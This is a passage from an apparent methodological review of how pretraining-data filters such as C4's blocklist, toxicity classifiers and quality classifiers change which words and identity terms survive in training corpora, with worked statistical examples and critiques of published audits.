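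PMI favours rare pairs. If two words occur *f* times in a corpus of *N* tokens, always together, their PMI is log₂(*N*/*f*). In a billion tokens, such a pair scores 29.9 if it occurs once and 19.9 if it occurs 1,000 times, although there is far more evidence for the second association. *A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score* (Rychlý, 2008) lists the words most associated with *break* in the British National Corpus. Nine of the top 15 by PMI, including *hoodoo* and *scapulum*, occurred near *break* five times or fewer. The Dice coefficient, on which logDice is based, gave *down*, *silence*, *into* and *leg*.

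Normalised PMI reduces this preference, because both of the invented pairs above would score 1. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) ranked the labels that an image classifier associated with men or women, and concluded that normalised PMI was the most useful measure in practice. However, normalising does not solve the problem of the ceiling on PMI with removal. If a filter removed 1% of tokens, a completely removed word would have a normalised PMI of 0.50 at a frequency of 100 per million and 0.33 at one per million.

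G², by contrast, gives higher scores to frequent pairs. Gries reports that, for the association between verbs and one English construction, the logarithm of co-occurrence frequency accounted for more than 99% of the variation in G². G² also grows with corpus size, so scores from a small removed set and a large retained set cannot be compared directly. LogDice avoids this problem because its formula does not include *N*. Its maximum is 14, and each additional point means the pair is twice as frequent relative to its two words. The developers of Sketch Engine, a corpus tool, recommend logDice for large corpora and for comparisons between corpora.

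None of these measures is best for every purpose. *Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) tested 16 and found that a group including PMI and Dice was more effective for low-frequency collocations. An audit mainly needs a measure whose changes are easy to interpret.

### A word that keeps its frequency but loses its neighbours

Suppose the input set in the opening example has a billion tokens, including 10,000 occurrences of *transgender*, and the filter is a blocklist that includes *sex*. Medical pages and legal pages about sex discrimination often use that word. The invented counts below show how often five words occur near *transgender*.

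| Neighbour | Input set | Removed set | Retained set | Per 1,000 uses of *transgender*, input | Per 1,000 uses, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hormone* | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 4.4 |
| *discrimination* | 150 | 105 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| *sex* | 300 | 300 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| *film* | 400 | 13 | 387 | 40 | 43 |
| *festival* | 250 | 7 | 243 | 25 | 27 |
| All uses of *transgender* | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | | |

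*Transgender* has a frequency of 10 per million in all three sets. Suppose *hormone* also loses exactly 10% of its 50,000 occurrences, because most of them are on pages about farming or sport. Then neither word's frequency changes, but the pair loses 80% of its occurrences. The four measures all detect this:

| *transgender* and *hormone* | Input set | Removed set | Retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
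| PMI | 8.64 | 11.64 | 6.47 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| logDice | 6.77 | 9.77 | 4.60 |
| G² | 1,174 | 1,603 | 120 |

PMI and logDice both fall by 2.17 from the input set to the retained set, which means the pair is about 4.5 times less frequent relative to the frequencies of its words. G² also falls, partly because the retained set is smaller.

PMI can also fail to reflect a loss. Suppose the filter had removed half of all occurrences of *hormone*, including half of those near *transgender*. The share of *transgender* windows containing *hormone* would fall from 2% to 1.1%, but PMI would stay at 8.64, because *hormone* became rarer everywhere. An audit should report both the change in share, which shows how the text near *transgender* changed in the retained training data, and the change in PMI, which shows whether the loss was greater near that word than elsewhere.

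The share is also easier to interpret because it measures association in only one direction. In Gries and Durrant's data, 81% of the uses of *regard* occur in the pattern *regard something as something*, but *regard* accounts for only 12% of that pattern's uses. A symmetric measure such as PMI combines these two facts into one number. An audit of an identity word usually needs only the first kind of percentage, the share of the word's uses that have a given neighbour.

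*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) links the two approaches. It measures gender bias by subtracting a word's PMI with male terms from its PMI with female terms. The word's overall frequency cancels, leaving the logarithm of the ratio between the word's share of the text near female terms and its share of the text near male terms. In Wikipedia, *nurse* was 3.7 times as likely to occur near female terms as near male ones.

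An auditor can label each occurrence of *transgender* as removed or retained and treat the two groups as separate words within the input set. The comparison is then a keyness calculation limited to the text around one word. *Hormone* occurs near 16% of the removed uses and 0.44% of the retained ones, a ratio of 36 and a log ratio of 5.17. *Film* has a log ratio of −1.7, which means it is more common near the retained uses.

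### Artefacts in neighbour lists

A blocked neighbour drops to zero by construction, as *sex* does in the table. The auditor should therefore set aside the blocked terms and their variants before ranking the rest, as with keywords.

Words that share documents with a blocked term also become less frequent. The blocklist in the example does not contain *hormone* or *discrimination* and has no rule about *transgender*, but the pairs disappeared because they were on pages that also contained *sex*. The filter removed these pairs without targeting transgender health. Every page that a blocklist removes contains at least one blocked term, so the auditor can identify which term caused the removal. If 150 of the 160 lost pairs were on pages where *sex* was the only blocked term, taking *sex* off the list would restore those 150.

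The remaining neighbours become more prominent even if the filter adds nothing. *Film* rises from 40 to 43 per 1,000 uses of *transgender*, although its count near the word falls from 400 to 387. Film and festival vocabulary would move up a ranked list of the word's neighbours in the retained set. An auditor who saw only that list might think the filter had favoured entertainment pages.

Filters that delete lines or passages can create new neighbours, because words on either side of the gap become adjacent. The auditor can avoid this by finding the windows in the original text and then checking which of their words survive. An auditor who counts tokens, the units into which a model's tokenizer splits text, can also miss a neighbour. Dodge and colleagues note that the developers of the language model T5 built its vocabulary from filtered C4. The blocked words were missing, so the tokenizer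 splits *sex* into *s* and *ex*. Counting whole words avoids this problem.

Low counts make neighbour lists unstable. Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, a cutoff they called simple but arbitrary. They also found it hard to show that two words co-occur less often than chance predicts. If two words each occur 10 times per million words, chance predicts one co-occurrence per 10 billion words for each position in the window. Their largest corpus had 44 million words, so chance alone would explain finding no co-occurrences of such a pair.

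Audits have two advantages here. In a trillion tokens, such a pair would co-occur within an eight-position window about 800 times by chance, so a much lower count would be informative. More importantly, an auditor can compare the retained set with the input set instead of with chance. *Discrimination* occurs 150 times near *transgender* in the input set, so removing 10% of those cases at random would leave about 135, but the retained set has 45.

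### Resampling the documents that contain the word

Valentini and colleagues give a quick formula for a confidence interval on the ratio of two shares. For *hormone*, the estimated ratio is 36, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 51. Like G², the formula ignores clustering, so the interval would be the same whether the 200 pairs came from 100 documents or five.

An auditor can account for clustering with a permutation test that shuffles labels only among the documents that contain *transgender* and recalculates the log ratio for *hormone* after each shuffle. This restriction keeps the test focused on which uses of *transgender* the filter removed, rather than on whether it removed the word unusually often.

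Suppose the filter removed 10% of these documents. If the 200 pairs are in 100 documents with two pairs each, random removal would take out about 10 of those documents and almost never more than 25. The filter removed 80, so chance can't explain the loss. If the pairs are in five documents with 40 pairs each, the filter removed four of the five, which would happen by chance in about one of every 2,000 shuffles. This is weak evidence if the auditor tested thousands of neighbours, so the corrections for multiple testing apply here too.

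If many of the pages come from a few sites, a bootstrap over hosts better estimates the uncertainty of the shift. The same resamples can be used to test how stable the whole list is. The auditor ranks the neighbours in each resample and calculates what share of the original top 50 reappears. If only half do, readers should not give much weight to any one word on the list.

### Reading concordances

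A *concordance* lists every occurrence of a word with the text on either side, usually one per line with the word centred. Church and Hanks describe how dictionary writers in the 1980s marked up printed concordances with coloured pens to separate a word's senses. Auditors can use the same method to check whether a statistical shift reflects a change in how the word is used.

Counts alone don't show what kind of text a word pair came from. *Hormone* might occur near *transgender* in advice from a clinic, in an insult or in a list of tags at the foot of a page, and all three would count equally. If most of the lost word pairs came from tag lists, the filter removed little medical information.

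One reasonable procedure is to draw 100 random lines from the removed set and 100 from the retained set, then mix them and hide which set each came from. One reader assigns each line to a category such as medical, legal, entertainment, abuse or web page boilerplate, and a second reader does the same to check that the categories are clear. In the example, *hormone* should appear near the word in about 16 of the removed lines and probably in at most one of the retained lines. If the readers put 20% of a sample of 100 in one category, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, assuming the lines come from different documents. To study one neighbouring word, an auditor can draw more lines that contain it.

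A window of four words on either side may not show that a passage quotes a court ruling or that the writer disagrees with the quotation, so auditors should be able to open the full document from any line. Dodge and colleagues checked at the document level, reading a random sample of 50 that mentioned *lesbian* or *gay* to see whether they were offensive or sexual.

### Word embeddings as an alternative

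A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words around it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never occur together. To find words whose use differs between two corpora, researchers commonly train embeddings on each, rotate one set of numbers to line up with the other, and look for words whose numbers still differ.

*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021) identifies three problems with this method. The rotation is fitted to match every word with itself, including words whose use has changed. Names tend to dominate the results, and retraining the embeddings on the same text can produce a different list.

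Their alternative is to find the 1,000 words most similar to a given word in each corpus and count how many are on both lists. The fewer words the lists share, the more the given word's use differs. In tweets by celebrities, *dam* was similar to *damm* and *huh* for younger authors but to *river* and *reservoir* for older ones. This method gave more consistent lists than rotation in every comparison they tested, but its accuracy varied more. On two small sets of German words that people had rated for differences in use, its correlations with the ratings were 0.86 and 0.59, compared with 0.80 and 0.81 for rotation.

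Embeddings can combine evidence that is too sparse for neighbour counts. If a filter removed *oestrogen*, *endocrinologist* and a dozen other rare medical words from around *transgender*, they might all fall below a minimum count, but the embedding of *transgender* could still change. Counting all the medical words as one category would achieve something similar. But as Valentini and colleagues point out, an auditor cannot tell whether a change in an embedding comes from words near the target or from indirect links through other words. In their tests, PMI and two kinds of embedding performed about equally well. The association of job titles with female terms in Wikipedia correlated with women's actual share of those jobs at 0.69 when measured by PMI, and at 0.71 when measured by either kind of embedding.

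The removed set can also be too small for this method. Gonen and colleagues considered only words that occurred at least 200 times in each corpus. If a filter removes 1% of a word's 10,000 occurrences, the removed set has only 100. Comparing the input set with the retained set avoids this problem, but the two are nearly the same text, so differences between training runs could hide the effect of the filter. An auditor would need to train embeddings on several randomly reduced corpora to measure that variation. Gonen and colleagues present their results as candidates for a person to check, so an auditor must also read concordances here.

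*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) looks for changes over time by comparing how well different language models predict the same words. Words with large differences included some with new senses, such as *plane* for an aircraft, and others in newly popular combinations, such as *skirt* in *hobble skirt*. An auditor could compare models trained on removed and retained text in the same way, but would have to work out whether each word differed in its sense or in the combinations it appeared in.

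### Neighbours in published audits

A search found no published audits that measure how a pretraining filter changes a word's neighbours. Existing audits mostly measure which texts filters remove or score poorly. *AboutMe* (2024), for example, compares removal rates for web pages across their authors' roles and regions, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how filters treat African American Language.

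Dodge and colleagues made the closest measurement, counting positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned *Jewish* or *Arab*. Near *Jewish*, 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near *Arab*. This 7.5-point gap depended heavily on the word list, since two other lists gave gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 points. It also varied by source, from 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles to almost zero in Al Jazeera articles.

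These counts come only from the retained text, so they cannot show how, if at all, filtering changed the gap. Running the same counts on the documents that the blocklist removed would show the blocklist's effect. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without blocklist filtering, so other researchers could make this comparison without a new crawl.

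## What blocklists and toxicity classifiers remove

Audits of filters for offensive text usually start from the blocklist that C4's developers applied to an April 2019 web crawl. Dodge and colleagues audited the blocklist's effects in 2021.

The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, where a false positive removes only one suggestion. The C4 developers used it to delete every document that contained any word on it. Because the list includes *sex*, this filter removed any medical leaflet or court ruling that used the word even once.

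### The topics of the removed documents

Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 removed documents at random and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, religion, gaming, infant care, law and politics.

The other 69% of documents weren't necessarily harmless. Some of the remaining clusters corresponded to hate speech, and a cluster's label describes its typical vocabulary, not every document in it. The researchers clustered only removed documents, so the clusters also can't show which topics were removed disproportionately.

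### Document length

Because the blocklist removed 7.6% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens, the removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the retained ones 427.

A blocklist produces a gap like this even if blocked words are scattered at random, because a longer document has more chances to contain one. Suppose half the documents in a corpus have 200 tokens and half have 2,000, and every token has the same tiny chance of being a blocked word. The filter then removes long documents about ten times as often as short ones. The removed documents average about 1,840 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the whole corpus.

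This distorts any comparison that counts documents. The table below shows the effect it would have in C4 on words unrelated to the blocklist. The calculation assumes that each word occurs at the same rate per token in both sets, its occurrences are scattered at random, and every document has the average length for its set.

| Occurrences per million tokens | Removed documents with the word | Retained documents with the word | Share of the word's documents removed | PMI with removal |
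|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.04% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 13% | 4.2% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 35% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 7.7% | 0.0 |

A rare word loses 21% of its documents, nearly three times the rate for all documents, only because the filter removed long documents. The neutral rate for rare words is therefore the share of tokens removed rather than the share of documents removed. The neutral rate falls as words become more common, so ranking words by the share of their documents removed partly ranks them by frequency.

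Counting occurrences per million tokens avoids this problem, but document length can still skew the results. Court rulings and novels are longer than most product pages, so a filter that removes long documents will remove legal and literary vocabulary even if it treats all subjects alike. Comparing the removed documents with a random sample matched for length can check for this.

### Identity terms

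Dodge and colleagues ranked 22 identity expressions by their PMI with removal. *Lesbian* and *gay* ranked highest, followed by *heterosexual*, *homosexual* and *bisexual*, while *European*, *white*, *straight* and *Christian* ranked lowest. The high rank of *heterosexual* suggests that the blocklist removed discussion of sexuality in general, not only text about minorities. *Straight* and *white* may rank low partly because they also have everyday senses that have little to do with identity.

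The researchers' chart of these scores runs from 0 to 2.5. If the scores count documents, as the caption suggests, document length alone could give a rare word a score of about 1.5, or 1.0 with natural logarithms. A mid-range score is therefore weak evidence that the blocklist affected a group. The order of the scores is more reliable, because length raises the scores of all rare words by about the same amount.

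Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 documents that the blocklist had removed and that mentioned *lesbian* and *gay*, and classed 22% and 36%, respectively, as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. If the sample was 50 documents for each word, the 95% intervals are about 13% to 35% and 24% to 50%. Most of the removed documents that mentioned these words were thus the kind of text the blocklist's users wanted to exclude, but a substantial minority were not. Without a matching sample from the retained set, no one can calculate what share of all inoffensive documents about gay people the blocklist removed.

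### Dialect labels from a model of tweets

To estimate which varieties of English the blocklist removed most, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that assigns each document a probability for four varieties, and labelled the document with the most probable one. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

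Length probably doesn't explain the gap. *Data Caricatures* found that in another web corpus, documents with a high African American score averaged 510 tokens, while those with a high white-aligned score averaged 785. If C4 is similar, length should have narrowed the gap.

White-aligned documents make up 97.8% of the retained set, so the four rates imply an overall removal rate of about 6.3%, but the corpus totals give 7.6%. *Data Caricatures*, which uses the same model and the same two versions of C4, later reported 447,032 African American documents before filtering and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%. Both discrepancies are far too small to account for the gap between dialects.

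A bigger problem is that the labels may not identify dialect at all. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, trained the model on 59.2 million tweets from 2013. They didn't know the users' race, so they used census data on the neighbourhoods the tweets came from, and the model learned a set of word frequencies for each of four demographic groups. It did well on tweets. Habitual *be*, as in *I be tripping*, was about 12 times as common in the tweets it aligned with African Americans as in those it aligned with white people.

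The model uses only single words, and the words it associates with African American neighbourhoods include respelled swear words. A web page full of profanity may therefore get the label because it contains the kind of vocabulary the blocklist targets, whatever dialect its author uses. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), a later paper on the same tweets, explains that a tweet can also score highly because of its author's neighbourhood. A web page usually has no author location attached, so its label depends on its words.

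The Hispanic figure is even less certain. The model put Spanish words in its Asian category, along with other foreign languages. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what the Hispanic and Asian categories represented, and built their corpora only from users with less than 5% of their language in the two combined.

For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American Language read a sample of the C4 texts that the model had labelled as the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of texts with a model probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, where the model was least accurate. Weighting each probability band by its number of texts gives an overall accuracy of about 42%. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

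With that many errors, the labels are weak evidence of the removal rate for the dialect itself. If 42% of the labelled documents in the input set were genuine, the blocklist could have produced the published removal rate of 42% by removing all of the genuine documents and none of the others, or by removing none of the genuine documents and 72% of the others.

Grammatical evidence makes it more likely that the loss is real. *Data Caricatures* used a second program to look for 17 constructions of the dialect, and all of them became less frequent after filtering. Sentences without a form of *to be*, such as *he at home*, were the most common construction before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. These constructions don't depend on swear words, but the program searched only documents that the dialect model had already selected.

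The blocklist also missed much of what it was supposed to catch. The three readers judged 29% of the dialect texts still in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate. Many of these contained blocked words written with asterisks or altered spellings. The readers agreed only slightly on which texts were inappropriate, so 29% is a rough estimate.

### Other filters on the same text

Most toxicity filters for pretraining data use web addresses, word lists or classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Some developers changed their methods in response to the C4 audit. The developers of RefinedWeb, a corpus for the Falcon models, filtered adult content by address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites the loss of legal and medical text to C4's blocklist, and evidence that classifiers remove too much text from minorities. The developers banned 4.6 million domains and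 scored other addresses by the words in them. This kind of filter doesn't examine the page's text, so the words it removes depend on which addresses it blocks.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter would remove. The researchers' term "post-colonial" includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

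| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
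| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier write that women are always the most affected by the word lists and toxicity classifiers. The results for C4's blocklist, FastText and profanity-check clearly support this, but Hatebase removes more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Perspective removes about 29 mentions of Western women per sample, only four or five more than if it removed them at the same rate as mentions of men.

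The two similarity filters, which score documents for quality, removed mentions of men at higher rates. They were poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia version removed sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful less often than it removed sentences in general. According to one of the paper's tables, it kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 93.5%.

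Some of the matches behind these rates are odd. The five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of slurs, include *married to* and *of white*, so the list would remove many ordinary sentences about people's spouses. The most frequent matches for C4's blocklist include *dick*, which is also a man's name, and this may account for some of the men's losses.

The rates for the word lists and toxicity classifiers also apply to single sentences. C4's developers deleted whole documents, which removed 21% of the corpus's tokens, so the share of mentions lost was probably well above the 2–4% in the table. The difference between mentions of men and women could change too, since a document that mentions a woman in one sentence may contain a blocked word in another.

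### Disagreement between classifiers

Of the three toxicity classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and FastText flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, but only 35.8% of FastText's. By these figures, profanity-check and FastText both flagged about 950 sentences, roughly a quarter of the 3,860 or so that at least one of them flagged.

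The classifiers disagree partly because of their cut-offs. Stranisci and Hardmeier flagged a sentence if Perspective or profanity-check gave it a toxicity probability of at least 0.8, and a lower cut-off would have flagged more. But profanity-check and FastText flagged similar numbers of sentences, so strictness can't be the main reason those two differ. A keyword list drawn from the text one classifier removes may therefore be a poor guide to what another removes, even if both developers say their filter removes toxic text.

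### Occupations and a narrow source of loss

Stranisci and Hardmeier also looked up the occupations of the people in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged. For men, the most frequent occupations were much the same as in the unfiltered text. For Western women, the most frequent was *pornographic actor*, which wasn't among their top five before filtering. *Model* also entered the top five for post-colonial women.

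This suggests that a narrow group of people accounts for part of the difference in removal rates between men and women. C4's blocklist removed about 930 mentions of Western women per sample, about 420 more than the 510 it would have removed at the rate for Western men. If about 420 of the removed mentions were of pornographic performers, and the blocklist kept few other mentions of them, it would have removed mentions of the other women at a rate only slightly above the men's.

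The paper ranks occupations but doesn't give counts, so readers can't do this calculation with real figures. The researchers could recalculate the rates without performers in pornography, just as an auditor can recalculate a word's removal rate without its largest host. If the gap disappeared, the filters would be removing pornography, as intended, and not text about women in general. If it remained, a developer would need to check what else in the sentences about women triggered the filters.

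### Rates among sentences already flagged

A second audit from the same research group, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher figures. It tested four pretraining filters: C4's blocklist, Hatebase, the FastText classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs after training. In this audit, C4's blocklist flagged 47.3% of sentences mentioning men, 61.4% of those mentioning women, and 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people.

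In the AAAI conference study by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same word list removed only 2–4% of mentions. The two studies identify people differently, but their rates differ mainly because they use different denominators. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates for identity groups only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The blocklist therefore flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women in that set, not 61.4% of all sentences about women.

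Rates like these can't be used to compare groups either. In the invented example below, the word list treats two groups identically, but other filters flag one of them more often.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the word list | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged only by other filters | 500 | 2,000 |
| Word list's rate among all sentences | 2% | 2% |
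| Word list's rate among flagged sentences | 80% | 50% |

The word list appears to flag group X far more often than group Y, although its true rate is the same for both and the filters together flag group Y more. At least one filter flagged every sentence in a flagged set, so a high rate for one filter tends to go with low rates for the others. For example, Hatebase's rate is 5.7% for cisgender mentions and 3.5% for transgender ones. The researchers attribute the lower rate to a lack of transgender vocabulary in the list, but it could also result from the blocklist flagging a larger share of the transgender sentences.

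The problem also affects the guardrails, even though they were not used to select the sentences. Two of the three guardrails agree moderately well with C4's blocklist, which is mostly sexual vocabulary. If a group's sentences are in the flagged set mostly because of that blocklist, the guardrails will tend to flag them too.

The published rates also conflict with the paper's description of the flagged set. For sentences mentioning men, the four filters' rates add up to 76.9%, so none of the four flagged at least 23% of these sentences. The researchers may have used other filters or thresholds to select the sentences, but they don't explain the discrepancy. They could also use their 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents to estimate rates that include text the filters would keep.

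### The figure for Central America

In the audit, C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people, and the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. The paper gives no count of these sentences, or of the documents and sites they came from.

The published percentages imply that the result doesn't come from a handful of sentences. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, and both rounded rates are possible only if there were at least 445 sentences. The smallest total that fits all seven published rates is 458, of which the blocklist would have flagged 455.

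The published pattern could still come from a handful of sites. If an adult site lists nationalities in a menu on every page, a crawl that included 450 of its pages would produce hundreds of nearly identical sentences, almost all flagged by the blocklist and almost none by a list of slurs. A crawl in which hundreds of sites sexualise Central American women would also match the pattern, and that would be a much more important finding.

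The paper's significance tests can't separate these explanations. Its confidence intervals for the identity groups treat each sentence as independent, although the researchers resampled whole documents when measuring agreement between filters. The selection of sentences also matters, because if every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, and the other three together flagged at most 8.7%, the blocklist must have flagged at least 91.3%.

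The number of hosts and the largest host's share of the sentences would largely show whether the sentences came from many sites or only a few. Until someone publishes those numbers, the 99.3% figure doesn't support the claim that pretraining filters remove most text about Central America. Even if the sentences came from many sites, the figure would describe only text that some filter had already flagged.

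### What human readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, considering the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

Their reasons show what a toxicity score leaves out. They wanted to keep 76 of the 500 sentences for their practical information and another 54 for expressing political views. One of the 76, which the FastText classifier had flagged, was about examining warts. But their decisions on similar text sometimes differed. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, but marked 22 for keeping because the sentences made sex workers visible, including an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad.

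The 88.5% is not an estimate for all the text that filters remove, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are likely to be harder cases than sentences that every system flags. The two students agreed on 85% of decisions, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because both kept most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

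The figure also needs a comparison with unflagged sentences. If the two students removed sentences at similar rates, their agreement figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of the whole sample, including the same 9%. They would have removed 11.5% of the flagged sentences, so a filter's flag seems to have had little connection with the students' decisions in this sample, though the choice of sentences may have weakened that connection.

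The result looks very different from that of Dodge and colleagues, who sampled documents mentioning either of two words and classed only 22% and 36% of them as non-offensive or non-sexual. But they read whole documents and judged whether the text was offensive or sexual, not whether a developer should remove it, and a reader can find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it. To estimate how much acceptable text a filter removes, an auditor could adapt the blind reading of concordance lines to whole documents, drawn at random from the removed set and matched for length with documents from the retained set.

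## What quality scores and language identification remove

Unlike blocklists and toxicity classifiers, which specify what to remove, most quality filters specify what to keep, namely the pages that score highest. The score depends on a page's subject, style and length and on its author's dialect, so an audit has to separate their effects.

### A quality score as a sum of log ratios

To build a typical quality classifier, developers collect exemplar texts, such as Wikipedia articles or books, and a random sample of a web crawl. They train a classifier to tell the two apart, then keep the crawled pages that it rates as most likely to be exemplars. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain, an ideal classifier of this kind gives page *x* the score

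score(*x*) = *p*ₑ(*x*) / [*p*ₑ(*x*) + *p*꜀(*x*)]

where *p*ₑ is the page's probability among the exemplars and *p*꜀ its probability in the crawl. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio *p*ₑ/*p*꜀.

If the classifier treats a page as a collection of independent words, the logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the log ratios of the page's words, with the exemplars as the target corpus and the crawl as the reference. Suppose *election* occurs 200 times per million words in the exemplars and 50 in the crawl, giving a log ratio of 2, while *checkout* occurs 5 and 80 times, giving −4. A page with three uses of *election*, one of *checkout* and otherwise neutral words has a total of 3 × 2 − 4 = 2. It is 4 times as probable among the exemplars as in the crawl, so its score is 4/5, or 0.8. A page twice as long with the same mix of words has a total of 4 and a score of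 0.94.

Real classifiers learn their weights from word sequences or embeddings, so they don't follow this sum exactly. Even so, the keywords of the removed set will largely be words that are rarer in the exemplars than in the crawl. If the developer names the exemplars, an auditor can measure those differences in frequency and concentrate on words that were removed more than the differences predict.

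Because the score is a ratio, the text that survives need not resemble the exemplars as a whole. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of both the exemplars and the crawl, and another makes up 1% of the exemplars and 0.01% of the crawl. Their ratios are 1 and 100, so a strict filter keeps the second and drops the first. Nait Saada and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a crawl. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the share shrank, but with two of the exemplar sets, models trained on the smallest shares predicted the exemplars worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

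### Perplexity filters and rules

A perplexity filter uses only half of the ratio. The developer trains a language model on the exemplars and measures how poorly it predicts each page, which is the page's *perplexity*. The filter doesn't compare the exemplars with the crawl, so ordinary sentences that are common in both can score well. Perplexity is an average per word, so longer pages don't automatically get more extreme scores.

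*AboutMe* tested a classifier and a perplexity filter that both used Wikipedia as their example of high-quality text. Across 50 topics, the two filters' average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with those of a program for identifying English, perhaps because both give low scores to pages with few complete English sentences. Readers therefore can't determine which topics lost the most from a developer's statement that it filtered "by similarity to Wikipedia".

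Rule sets don't use exemplars. A widely copied set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, keeps pages of 50 to 100,000 words that contain at least two of eight common words, such as *the* and *of*, and limits repetition, symbols and bullet points. Although none of these rules is based on subject, in *AboutMe* they removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Much of the gap comes from the length rule, which 33% of the fashion pages and 13% of the legal pages broke.

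Rules can also reject an article because of the menus around it. *Fine PT-PT Web* tested deleting short and repeated lines before applying its rules. In one collection of Portuguese pages, this raised the number of surviving documents from 9.19 million to 10.94 million.

### Predictability of the removed text

*Fine PT-PT Web* also checked its rules using language models instead of word counts. It measured how well four models predicted 10,000 documents removed by each set of rules and, for comparison, 10,000 random documents that had passed the rules. The measure was bits per byte, where fewer bits mean more predictable text.

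The text removed by the two sets of general quality rules was harder for all four models to predict than the surviving text. The text removed for repetition was the easiest of all, so a perplexity filter used alone would tend to keep it. One of the four models, trained mainly on English, predicted everything worse but gave the same order, so the order probably reflects the structure of the text rather than how well the models handle Portuguese.

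For the sample of removed documents, the developers chose the ones that broke each rule most badly, so the results describe the clearest cases and leave out the documents that narrowly failed, where mistakes are most likely. Predictability also gives no information about subject, because a page of rare medical terms and a page of garbled characters can both score badly. Taking a random sample from the removed set and reporting a keyword list alongside the bits per byte would address both problems.

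### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) carried out an early audit of a quality classifier, the one used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as examples of high-quality text, and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

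They then used *regression*, which estimates how a score changes with one feature when the other measured features stay the same. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used *I* or *you* scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher.

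A second regression compared 968 schools. Articles from larger schools and from urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average by about one point, and all the features together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The regression did not control for topic or length, so topic could account for some of the urban advantage if students at urban schools write more about national politics. The result shows whose articles the filter would tend to keep, but not whether a rural student would score lower than an urban student for an article on the same subject.

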